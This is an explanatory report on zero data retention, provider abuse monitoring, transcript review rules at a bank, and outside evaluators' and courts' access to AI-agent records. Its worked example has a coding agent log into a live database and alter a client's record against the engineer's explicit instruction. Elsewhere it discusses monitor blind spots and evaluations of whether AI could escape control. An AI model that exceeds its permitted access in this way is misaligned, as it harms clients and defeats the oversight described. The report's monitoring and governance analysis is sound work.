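| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | None, except flagged text for up to two years | Anthropic, if flagged | Ask Anthropic | Anthropic, as classifier results |
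| Anthropic, EFS with all controls on | Prompts and responses, over a rolling window | The customer's cloud storage | No, but ask about flagged text | The customer |

The exception for suspected child abuse images applies to every OpenAI row. The table also leaves out application data, such as uploaded files, which follows separate rules.

With Private Retention, OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's than the August announcement suggested. Both companies reserve the right to require storage for their most capable models. Anthropic applied its rule to everyone who used certain models, while OpenAI's applies to specific customers and, in this tier, normally keeps people from reading the text. A bank that signs with OpenAI because of ZDR should ask how much notice it would get before a change, and check that it could move its agents to another model in that time.

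### The provider's software keeps reading

One objection to both systems is that they aren't really zero retention. The provider keeps no copy of its own, but its software can still access the customer's copy for weeks. Convective similarly says that OpenAI's system has moved the retention into storage the customer owns.

PSP and EFS reveal little to the provider that it didn't already process, because its software had to read the text in order to answer. But under ordinary ZDR, the text also soon stops existing outside the customer's own files, so there is nothing to find if someone breaks into the system ten days later or a court demands the records. PSP and EFS keep a store of recent sessions. At the bank, this store could cover up to 43,000 sessions at a time, and it may contain the same password many times.

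How much this matters depends on what the customer already keeps. If the bank runs its own monitor, it already has the transcripts, and a second encrypted copy under the same rules adds only a little risk. A law firm that deliberately keeps no transcripts would have to create a sensitive archive just to use the model. It might be better off with an older model under ordinary ZDR, even if that model does the work less well.

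Lawyers may also disagree about whether it counts as disclosure when software reads the data. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on PSP, quotes a Gartner analyst who thinks such designs could help regulated companies adopt AI, but advises each company to check its own legal requirements.

### What a customer can check

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that PSP is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. Customers can check part of the promise themselves. When a customer uses its own key with Claude, the audit logs of the customer's cloud provider record every operation Anthropic performs with that key. The bank also controls the storage, so it can log every access to a record.

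These logs can reveal gross misuse. If the provider's software normally decrypts 5,000 records a day but decrypts 200,000 one Sunday, the bank can ask why and withdraw the key while it waits for an answer. It should find out beforehand whether withdrawing the key also cuts off the model, since that would leave 400 engineers without it.

The logs can't show what happens after decryption. An entry might record that Anthropic's service used the key at 14:07, but it would look the same whether a classifier read the text and discarded it or an employee copied it to a laptop. Neither the key nor the log covers the moment when the model first processes the prompt, because the provider needs readable text for that.

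Attestation could fill some of this gap by proving which software had received the key, but neither company's announcement offers it to customers. Until one of them offers it, the bank is relying on a contract and the provider's reputation for the most important part of the promise, that only software reads the text. The bank is still better off than under ordinary retention, where it has no log of its own and no key to withdraw.

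### Investigators lose evidence

A provider that can't read the text will find it harder to investigate a case. In August, before Anthropic had announced EFS, Gogia said the dispute was about where the evidence should be kept. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. He added that PSP detects abuse but doesn't give a company a forensic record, and that ZDR moves the burden of keeping evidence without removing it.

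A provider that can't read the sessions has trouble telling real alerts from false ones. Suppose its software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the bank's sessions, or ten a week, many of them from the security team's Thursday exercises. In the week of the theft, OpenAI would see 11 alerts with similar categories and severities, only one of them real. Suspending the account would stop 400 engineers from working, but if OpenAI ignored the alerts, it would miss the thief. Someone who could read the sessions would probably find the real alert in minutes, but under both systems that person has to work for the bank.

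The provider also has more trouble connecting attacks on different customers. If the same thief attacks three banks, OpenAI gets three alerts but can't read the commands to find out whether they match. Anthropic's investigators would have found it harder to connect the sessions in the September threat report if each customer had held a separate piece of the evidence. Automated systems could compare the pieces only if each customer's terms let them combine its data with that of other customers, and it isn't clear from the announcements that they do.

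PSP's records also expire after 30 days. If a bank discovered a break-in about three months after it happened, as Anthropic did with one incident in its own tests, the records would already be gone. The bank could avoid this by keeping its own transcripts for longer, but it would then have to protect them for longer too.

The evidence still exists, however, and the customer can choose to share it. This works well for an honest bank. Its investigators know the engineers and the systems, and they can see the whole session, while a provider's reviewer might see only an excerpt. The bank needs its own people to open alerts the same day, because it can't expect the provider to do it.

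### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Suppose the customer is a small company whose owner uses Claude or an OpenAI model to plan attacks on hospitals. An alert sent to this customer would only prompt the owner to be more careful. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discusses this case directly in its announcement, but their systems would handle it differently.

Under PSP, OpenAI gets a category and severity whatever the customer does, so it can still close the account. The owner could delete the stored records after an alert, though OpenAI's index would make the deletion detectable. OpenAI can stop the use of its model, but it can't warn the targeted hospital because it can't see which hospital it is.

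The provider could then move the customer to Safety Retention and have staff read whatever its classifiers flag, but it must first notify the customer in writing. An owner who gets the notice will probably move to another provider, perhaps to an open model that nobody monitors. Safety Retention is more useful when the wrongdoer is one of the customer's users and the customer is willing to help.

Under EFS, the flags go to the customer, whose people "take it from there". Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any signal from the new layer that also goes to Anthropic. If there is none, the customer could ignore every Safety Case, and Anthropic would have to rely on its checks of single requests. Those checks can block the most obviously harmful requests, and Anthropic's terms for ZDR let it keep their results and store flagged text to combat misuse. But Anthropic said it wanted more than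 single-request checks because a patient attacker can split the work into innocent-looking pieces. Without a signal to Anthropic, the new layer might add little protection against a dishonest customer.

Both companies reduce this risk by approving customers for these terms individually. A large bank with regulators and a known address is much less likely to plan an attack than an anonymous customer. Consumer plans, where anyone can sign up, keep ordinary retention. Approval can't rule out a dishonest owner of a real company, and it gets harder as more customers qualify. It also does little to screen the customers of a software company who send requests through its account, so an honest company could still have an attacker among thousands of users it has never met.

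A provider could protect itself further without reading any text. For example, it could require the customer to report within a few days what it found for each serious alert, and restrict the account if no report arrives. The customer could lie, but it would have to keep its lies consistent as alerts accumulated, and the provider could compare each report with the categories it sees. For the bank, this would mean a little more paperwork on perhaps ten alerts a week. Before signing, the bank should ask both companies whether they expect such reports and what happens to its access if one is late.

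## Setting rules for review inside an organisation

If the bank keeps its own transcripts, whether for a local monitor or under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it has to decide which employees may read them. Harrow Shipping expects the bank to protect its balance from curious employees as well as from outside companies. The transcripts also show how 400 engineers work, including when each one starts, what they don't know and how often they make the agent try again. A bank that collects them to catch five harmful sessions a week could easily end up using them to rank its staff.

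The bank can reduce both risks by having software scan every session and people read very few. It then needs rules about who may open a transcript and why, a record of each time someone does, and dates for deleting what it keeps.

### What administrators can already get

Agent logs have become much more detailed. OpenAI added Codex logs to its compliance platform in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that large customers could receive prompts, responses and tool calls from every version of Copilot. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, *Design your compliance integration* and *Monitoring usage* for the Claude Code entries, OpenAI's *Governance* for the Codex entry, and GitHub's *Monitor agentic activity* and a related help page for the audit-log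 entry.

| Log | What it contains | How long it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Enterprise accounts, through the Compliance API | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results, but not the model's reasoning | Six years by default, or the customer's own limit |
| Claude Code, telemetry sent to the customer | Tool names, timings and similar details; prompts, responses and commands if the customer turns them on | The customer decides |
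| Codex, with a ChatGPT sign-in | Prompts, responses, user, time and model | Up to 30 days |
| GitHub Copilot, audit log | Agents' actions on GitHub, but not prompts sent from engineers' machines | 180 days |
| GitHub Copilot, session records | Prompts, responses and tool calls | The last 48 hours through the API; the customer decides how long to keep a stream |

Companies usually send such logs to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects events from across the business and raises alerts. Claude Code only supplies the events, so the customer's SIEM has to identify the suspicious ones. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal process that instead starts with an alert from security software on an engineer's machine. An AI triage agent then reads the Codex logs to find out what the engineer asked for and what the agent did, and security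 staff review its analysis. OpenAI also uses these logs to study how employees are adopting Codex.

Permissions can give more access than monitoring requires. One Anthropic permission covers employees' chats, files and projects as well as their coding sessions. If a company creates a key with this permission to monitor coding agents, the key can also be used to read what an employee asked Claude about a medical appointment. Only the account's primary owner can create such a key for the whole company, so the owner should check what else it gives access to before handing it to the security team.

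The Compliance API doesn't cover the bank's sessions, so the bank has to collect transcripts itself. When engineers sign in with an API key, as the bank's do, the telemetry identifies the installation and the session but not the person. Anthropic suggests adding the user's identity. The bank could add a staff code such as E-217 instead of a name, and let only the head of security keep the list that matches codes to names. The engineer's name may still appear in a transcript, but analysts could close many alerts without knowing whose session it was.

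### Sorting projects by sensitivity

It's easier to set the rules for a whole project in advance than to argue about each transcript. The bank might use four classes.

| Project | Agent use | Where the monitor runs | Who may open a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Any approved agent | Anywhere | One analyst |
| Internal tools | Any approved agent | Local filter, then an external monitor | One analyst, with a second approval |
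| Client data and payments, including the fee program | One approved agent, with test data and dummy passwords | Local filter, then an external monitor that gets redacted text | One analyst, with a second approval |
| Legal matters and staff investigations | None unless the legal department agrees | The bank's own servers only | A lawyer first |

OpenAI seems to have published the closest example of such limits. Its settings let Codex write only in its workspace and engineers' development folders unless it gets approval, and they block sites such as pastebin.com. These settings limit the damage an agent can do, but the published rules don't restrict what it can read. For its most sensitive projects, the bank should keep the code off machines where agents run, or deny the agent's account access to it.

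Some tools limit monitoring in a similar way. DX, a company that measures how engineering teams work, attributes code to people or AI only in repositories the customer has chosen, according to DX's *Security and privacy*. Administrators can add folders from which DX also collects session data, so the bank should check that list too.

### From the alert to the transcript

Suppose the agent has logged in to the live database and changed Harrow Shipping's record. The review could run like this.

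1. The analyst receives an alert with a session number, the category "forbidden database access", a severity score, the project's class and the code E-217. It contains no text from the session.
2. She checks the bank's own records for an explanation, such as a manager's approval for a repair or a scheduled security exercise. If she finds one, she notes it and closes the alert.
3. If she finds none, she asks to open the session and writes down what she needs to learn: "Did the engineer authorise this login?"
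4. A second person, outside the engineer's team, approves or refuses. In an emergency the analyst can open the transcript at once, and the second person checks her reason by the next working day.
5. The review software opens that one session for 24 hours, with passwords hidden and downloads turned off. It records who opened it, when and why.
6. The analyst records her finding, and the software sets the deletion date.

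The transcript clears the engineer here because its first line shows that she told the agent not to touch the live database. A log without prompts would have left out that instruction. Collecting less data about employees usually protects them, but it can also leave them unable to show that the agent acted against their instructions.

This procedure needn't take longer than reading every flagged transcript. If the monitor raises 100 alerts a week and the bank's records explain 60 of them, people would read the other 40 transcripts, or 0.4% of the week's sessions. At two minutes per alert, three per approval and ten per transcript, the work would take about 12 hours, compared with about 17 for reading all 100. A misleading ticket could lead an analyst to close a real incident, so the bank should attach misleading tickets to some of its planted transcripts.

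Anthropic says that under Access Transparency, its staff may view a customer's retained data only for safety review or incident response, and that the record of each view includes a reason code. Anthropic also records each use of the Compliance API, but the record identifies the key that made the request rather than the person. If five of the customer's analysts share a key, nobody can tell which of them read the session. The record also doesn't cover what happens after the customer copies a transcript into its own SIEM, so the bank's review software has to keep its own log.

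### Roles at the bank

| Role | What they see without asking | When they can open a transcript | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Their own sessions, and alerts about them unless security suspects the account | Their own, until the deletion date | Change or delete the stored copy |
| Manager | Cost and tool use for groups of at least ten people | Never; security sends a written finding if the manager has to act | Search by employee, or use the logs in appraisals |
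| Security analyst | Alerts with staff codes | One at a time, with a reason and any approval the project requires | Browse sessions, or approve their own request |
| Lawyer | Alerts from legal projects | First, if a transcript may contain legal advice | Pass on advice that the analyst doesn't need |
| Auditor | The record of openings and deletions | A sample of those that others have opened, to check the reasons | Change the record |

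The manager's row will probably cause the most disagreement, because the figures are easy to get. OpenAI lets administrators export the number of sessions and messages for each Codex user, and GitHub lets them filter agent sessions by the person who started them. A manager could mistake heavy use of the agent for productivity, or short, precise prompts for idleness. OpenAI leaves lines of code out of its compliance exports partly because counting them can encourage the wrong behaviour. DX recommends looking at patterns across teams and inspecting the underlying work before acting on an unusual result.

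A privacy setting may hide transcripts without stopping their collection. In DX's product, an administrator can set transcript visibility to "Nobody", but DX still stores and analyses the transcripts. A separate setting stops DX from collecting message text, but DX still keeps records of each session and the tools used. DX says its product does not monitor developers' behaviour, but employees may disagree, since these records include start times and email addresses.

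The bank should also separate the people who study usage from those who investigate incidents. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup* (2026) reports that OpenAI recommends three owners for Codex, one each for the workspace, security and analytics. The analytics owner connects both the usage statistics and the compliance logs, which contain prompts and responses. At the bank, that person would need only the statistics. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes separate administrator permissions for viewing audit logs and agent sessions, so a company can make this kind of division.

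### Legally privileged files

Legal privilege protects certain confidential communications between lawyers and their clients from disclosure in a dispute. Suppose customers are threatening to sue a bank over overdraft fees, and the bank's lawyers ask an engineer to work out how many people overpaid. If the engineer's AI agent opens a memo from the lawyers, its transcript contains legal advice. Letting more people read that advice can weaken the protection, and the rules differ between countries. In European Commission competition investigations, for example, communications with a company's in-house lawyers aren't protected. The EU's highest court confirmed this in 2010 in a case brought by Akzo Nobel.

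The legal department should mark a project involving legal advice before work begins, so that the monitor stays on the bank's servers and alerts go to a lawyer. If the agent uploads a file, the lawyer can give the analyst the time, the command and the destination without sharing the memo. Marking projects will sometimes miss legal advice, because an agent can also come across it while working on an unmarked project. An analyst who finds some should stop reading and pass the session to the lawyer, and the software should then block other reviewers from opening it.

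### Deletion dates

Keeping transcripts for 90 days instead of 30 would help with break-ins discovered late, but the bank would have about 129,000 transcripts to protect instead of 43,000. The bank might choose 90 days for ordinary sessions and a year for confirmed incidents. It could keep the record of each time a transcript was opened for longer, if the written reasons don't quote the transcripts.

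Deletion has to cover every copy, including those in the SIEM, in backups and in tickets where an analyst pasted an extract. The bank should also check the retention limits of any product that stores the data. *Data handling and privacy*, from the monitoring software vendor Grafana Labs, gives a default retention period of 30 days and an allowed range of 14 days to a year. The company's coding-agent tools collect only metadata unless the customer asks for more.

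A lawyer who needs a transcript for a dispute has to save it before the deletion date. At Anthropic, a shorter limit for stored sessions takes effect immediately, and lengthening it later doesn't restore expired transcripts. A court can order the bank to suspend deletion.

### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers these transcripts because they contain information about engineers and sometimes about clients. Harrow Shipping is a company, so its balance generally isn't personal data, but the name of its finance director is.

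Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires data minimisation, so the bank may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) presents zero retention as consistent with this principle. The GDPR doesn't require zero retention, however, and a bank with a good reason to keep transcripts for 90 days can do so. Under Article 5(1)(b), it can't freely reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A manager who wants security transcripts for a pay review would therefore need a separate legal justification.

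Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. European regulators' guidance from 2017 lists systematic monitoring and data about vulnerable people, including employees, among the signs of high risk. Under that guidance, two such signs usually make an assessment necessary, so the bank should do one. In it, the bank has to explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and can use its test results as evidence. In the invented redaction test, the monitor caught only three fewer of the 50 planted incidents when it saw typed placeholders, so the bank would have to explain why catching those three justifies exposing everyone's prompts and clients' names.

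### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance includes in this class AI intended to monitor or evaluate performance at work, a category set out in point 4(b) of the Act's Annex III. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the Commission's examples include tools that monitor workers' behaviour.

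A monitor that only judges whether an agent broke its instructions arguably falls outside this category, but it would almost certainly fall within it if the bank used its scores to rank engineers. Article 6(3) exempts some lower-risk systems, but Faegre Drinker notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their reliability or behaviour. The bank should put the monitor's purpose in writing and reassess its classification for any new use.

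For a high-risk system, Article 26 would give the bank these duties, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page:

- **Logs, Article 26(6).** The bank must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, says otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.
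- **Notice, Article 26(7).** Before using the system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.
- **Impact assessment, Article 26(9).** The bank must use the information supplied with the system when it carries out an assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR.

The six-month rule covers logs from the high-risk system itself. If that system is the monitor, the bank might only have to keep a record of the monitor's scores and alerts, rather than every coding session. Six months of sessions would be about 260,000 transcripts, so the bank should ask its lawyers before assuming it must keep them all.

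These duties haven't started yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. The bank's monitor is stand-alone software, so the earlier date would apply.

The bank should tell its staff before then, because the GDPR already requires it to inform people about how it uses their data. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also lets countries give workers stronger protection, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance.

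### New York's notice rule

New York takes a narrower approach. Section 52-c of the state's Civil Rights Law requires private employers that monitor employees' email, phone calls or internet use to give new employees written notice, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The law doesn't mention AI agents, but logging an engineer's prompts to an online model plausibly counts as monitoring internet use.

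The law exempts some processes that manage the type or volume of traffic, don't target a particular person and exist only to maintain or protect computer systems. An automated security monitor might qualify, but an analyst who opens one engineer's sessions would have a much weaker case. If the bank has a New York office, giving everyone notice is simpler than relying on the exemption. In its European offices, the GDPR requires a legal basis and a limit on what the bank collects, as well as notice.

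### Signs that the rules are failing

The store of transcripts may become one of the bank's most attractive targets for thieves. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet, with chat histories and secret keys among more than a million log entries. An audit log can also expose redacted data. Shrivastava and Gupta describe a Salesforce audit trail that holds both the masked prompt and the original, so a thief who got into it could read everything the masking had hidden from the model's provider.

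Elastic hides its agent logs from general security staff and gives full access only to the small team that runs the system. The bank can do the same, and it should also keep its agents out of the log store. The monitor's key should be read-only, because Anthropic's Compliance API also offers a permission to delete chats and files permanently. Bulk downloads, transcripts opened without a matching alert and new keys that nobody requested are signs of trouble. The bank could also plant a fake password in a few stored transcripts. If anyone tries to use it, someone has probably read a transcript and misused what they found.

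Unopened alerts are easier to measure. If the usual time to open an alert rises from two hours to four days, the bank has too many alerts or too few analysts. Analysts who close most alerts within seconds probably aren't checking the bank's records. If the second approver has granted each of the last 500 requests within a minute, the approval has become a formality, and the auditor should look at some of the reasons. Extra logging won't solve these problems, as OpenAI's unheeded warning before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

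Engineers who dislike the monitoring may switch to tools that the bank can't see. Elastic's logs don't cover a personal Cursor account, for example. A team may have switched if its sessions with the approved agent fall from 25 per engineer a week to ten while it delivers as much code as before. Connections from the team's machines to other AI providers would be stronger evidence. The bank should ask the team why before it blocks anything, because the approved agent may be slower or worse.

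Explaining the monitoring in advance may prevent some of this. Before its rollout, Elastic published an internal page listing what it would collect, who could search it and why, and it reports no pushback on the principle. But Elastic could promise that nobody was reading code or conversations, because it didn't collect them. The bank does collect them, so it can promise less. It can tell engineers that software reads every session, that a person reads perhaps one in 250, and that they can find out when someone has opened theirs, once any investigation is over.

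## Giving access to evaluators, regulators and courts

The bank's review rules bind only its own staff. Safety evaluators, regulators and judges outside the bank and its provider may also ask for transcripts. They often have a good reason, since neither company is a neutral source on how its agents behave. But a transcript sent to a court still contains details of Harrow Shipping's overdraft.

This problem is hardest for AI companies, because they also use agents in their own research. The transcripts of those agents contain training methods and unreleased results that would be valuable to competitors, but they are also the main evidence of whether the agents behave properly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier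 in development. On this view, outsiders have to work inside the company while it is building the model.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team of six from METR. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

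The table compares the two arrangements. The description of METR's access at Anthropic comes from a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Several of OpenAI's terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

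| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Agreed separately with each assessor. METR, for example, examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Workplace | Anthropic's offices, on company equipment | On site. Transluce's staff use OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI must approve each person |
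| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish their own reports, and OpenAI can ask for time to fix problems first |
| Disputes | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

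OpenAI's narrower scope drew criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

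Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in June, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs, but needs OpenAI's confirmation if the logs are missing. The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report, but it lets OpenAI control evidence that only its staff can supply. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right an essential part of the deal.

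Transluce accepted a more serious limit on what it can publish. For six weeks its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning and a large number of old transcripts. But it can't publish any results about internal-only models. Companies often run their most capable models internally before release, so the public report may leave out the model that matters most. The board's safety committee will get the full version.

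It is reasonable to delay publishing a report that describes an exploitable flaw in a monitor. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time for fixes among the principles OpenAI published in September. There is much less reason to delay a finding about an agent's past actions, and a sensible agreement would treat the two differently.

Both arrangements give evaluators less independence than bank examiners have. The law gives examiners their access, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't end it. METR is funded by donations, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, so neither depends for its income on the company it evaluates, but both still need that company to invite them back. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports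 that the limits may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a little more reason to grant its requests.

### What redaction did to METR's report

The first large test of Anthropic's terms came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI.

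METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table listing the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and roughly how much METR's conclusions depend on it, but they can't judge for themselves what it means.

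A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. In the company's reply, White (2026) refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

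Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold the evidence from the public. If it shows how to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing it could add to the risk that METR was measuring. But that is a weaker reason to withhold it from a few legislators, who could have read it in a closed room. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is too young to have settled methods for an auditor to apply. She argues that researchers have to debate the evidence in public before anyone can write standards, and they can't do that if everyone has to trust an evaluator's private judgement.

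Evaluators with access also become targets for thieves. In a security update, METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, at one point trying to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. It sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels and uses codenames for unreleased models, so that few of its staff know which company each model belongs to. Working on the company's equipment also leaves less to steal from the evaluator.

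### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had shared or with whom.

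The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

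The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. An employee can have a duty to help an investigator and still send material that company policy forbids sharing. A company can also enforce a real policy more harshly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Judging the case would require the policy, the messages and information about how OpenAI treated similar breaches, none of which OpenAI has released.

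A vague line between cooperating with an investigation and leaking is dangerous for employees and bad for the investigation. OpenAI's November terms make the line clearer with a list of approved employees and a procedure for confirming what they say. This protects approved employees who answer questions, but it does little for an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something the company would prefer to keep quiet. A better rule would let any employee contact the evaluator about a safety problem. The evaluator, who is already bound to confidentiality, would work out with the company what can become public. The bank could adopt the same rule for its auditor.

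### When a court orders a provider to keep everything

A court order overrides a deletion date in a contract. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumers' deleted chats and the traffic of API customers with ordinary retention. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom it had no stored logs to preserve.

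OpenAI objected and lost in June. The parties later agreed that OpenAI's duty to keep new logs would end on 26 September, and the judge approved this in October. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had flagged.

If the bank's agents had been running on OpenAI's API under ordinary terms, the order would have made OpenAI keep transcripts it had promised to delete, even though the bank was not a party to the dispute. The order covered a little over 19 weeks, so at the assumed 10,000 sessions a week, OpenAI would have kept about 194,000 of the bank's transcripts. This is the case's strongest practical argument for zero retention, because a provider acting in good faith would still have had to keep them.

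The publishers asked OpenAI to disclose 120 million consumer conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only relevant conversations, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges considered it enough protection to remove identifiers and limit who may read the material through a protective order. The experiment with redacted interviews showed that removing identifiers may not be enough, so users' privacy depends heavily on how well the protective order works.

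When the customer controls the storage, a court is likely to ask the customer, not the provider, for the records. If the bank uses Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, recent sessions are stored in its own cloud account, and in a US lawsuit it would normally have to preserve and produce the relevant ones itself. The bank would then know about the demand and could argue that Harrow Shipping's balance is irrelevant. If the provider held the log, the bank might not learn of the order until it was public.

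### Whether a conversation with an AI is privileged

Two American trial courts reached different results in February 2026. In one case, *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used the consumer version of Claude to write up his possible defence, then sent the documents to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could read them because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had directed the work.

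In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment lawsuit used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The magistrate judge refused to make her hand over the material. He relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects preparation for a lawsuit and is usually lost only if the material reaches the opponent or is likely to. He regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so he did not think she lost that protection by typing into it.

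The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because their outcomes depended largely on who was preparing the case and which protection applied. Neither binds other courts, and neither decided how the protections apply to an agent used under a business contract that forbids training and limits retention. When the bank's lawyers ask an engineer to count the customers who overpaid on overdrafts, they should give the instruction in writing, name the agent and account to use, and keep the transcript out of any external monitor. These steps give the bank its best argument under both rulings but don't guarantee protection.

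### What European regulators can demand

The EU AI Act lets regulators penalize a provider for refusing access, which METR and the British committee could not do. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to supply its documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply.

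These powers could plausibly cover transcripts of an AI company's own agents, if the company needs them to show that it has managed a serious risk. But the Act mostly regulates models placed on the European market, and its recitals exclude some purely internal uses. A provider might therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased research agent, at least until a version of it goes on sale.

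For high-risk systems, Article 21 will let national authorities demand the automatic logs that a provider controls, and Article 74 will let them see source code, but only when necessary and when other tests have proved insufficient. Those duties, and the deployer's own duty to keep logs, are postponed to December 2027 or later. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and to ask only for data that they strictly need. A regulator who wanted to know whether the bank's agents entered a live database could justify asking for the sessions that involved that database, but would struggle to justify asking for all 43,000 sessions in a month.

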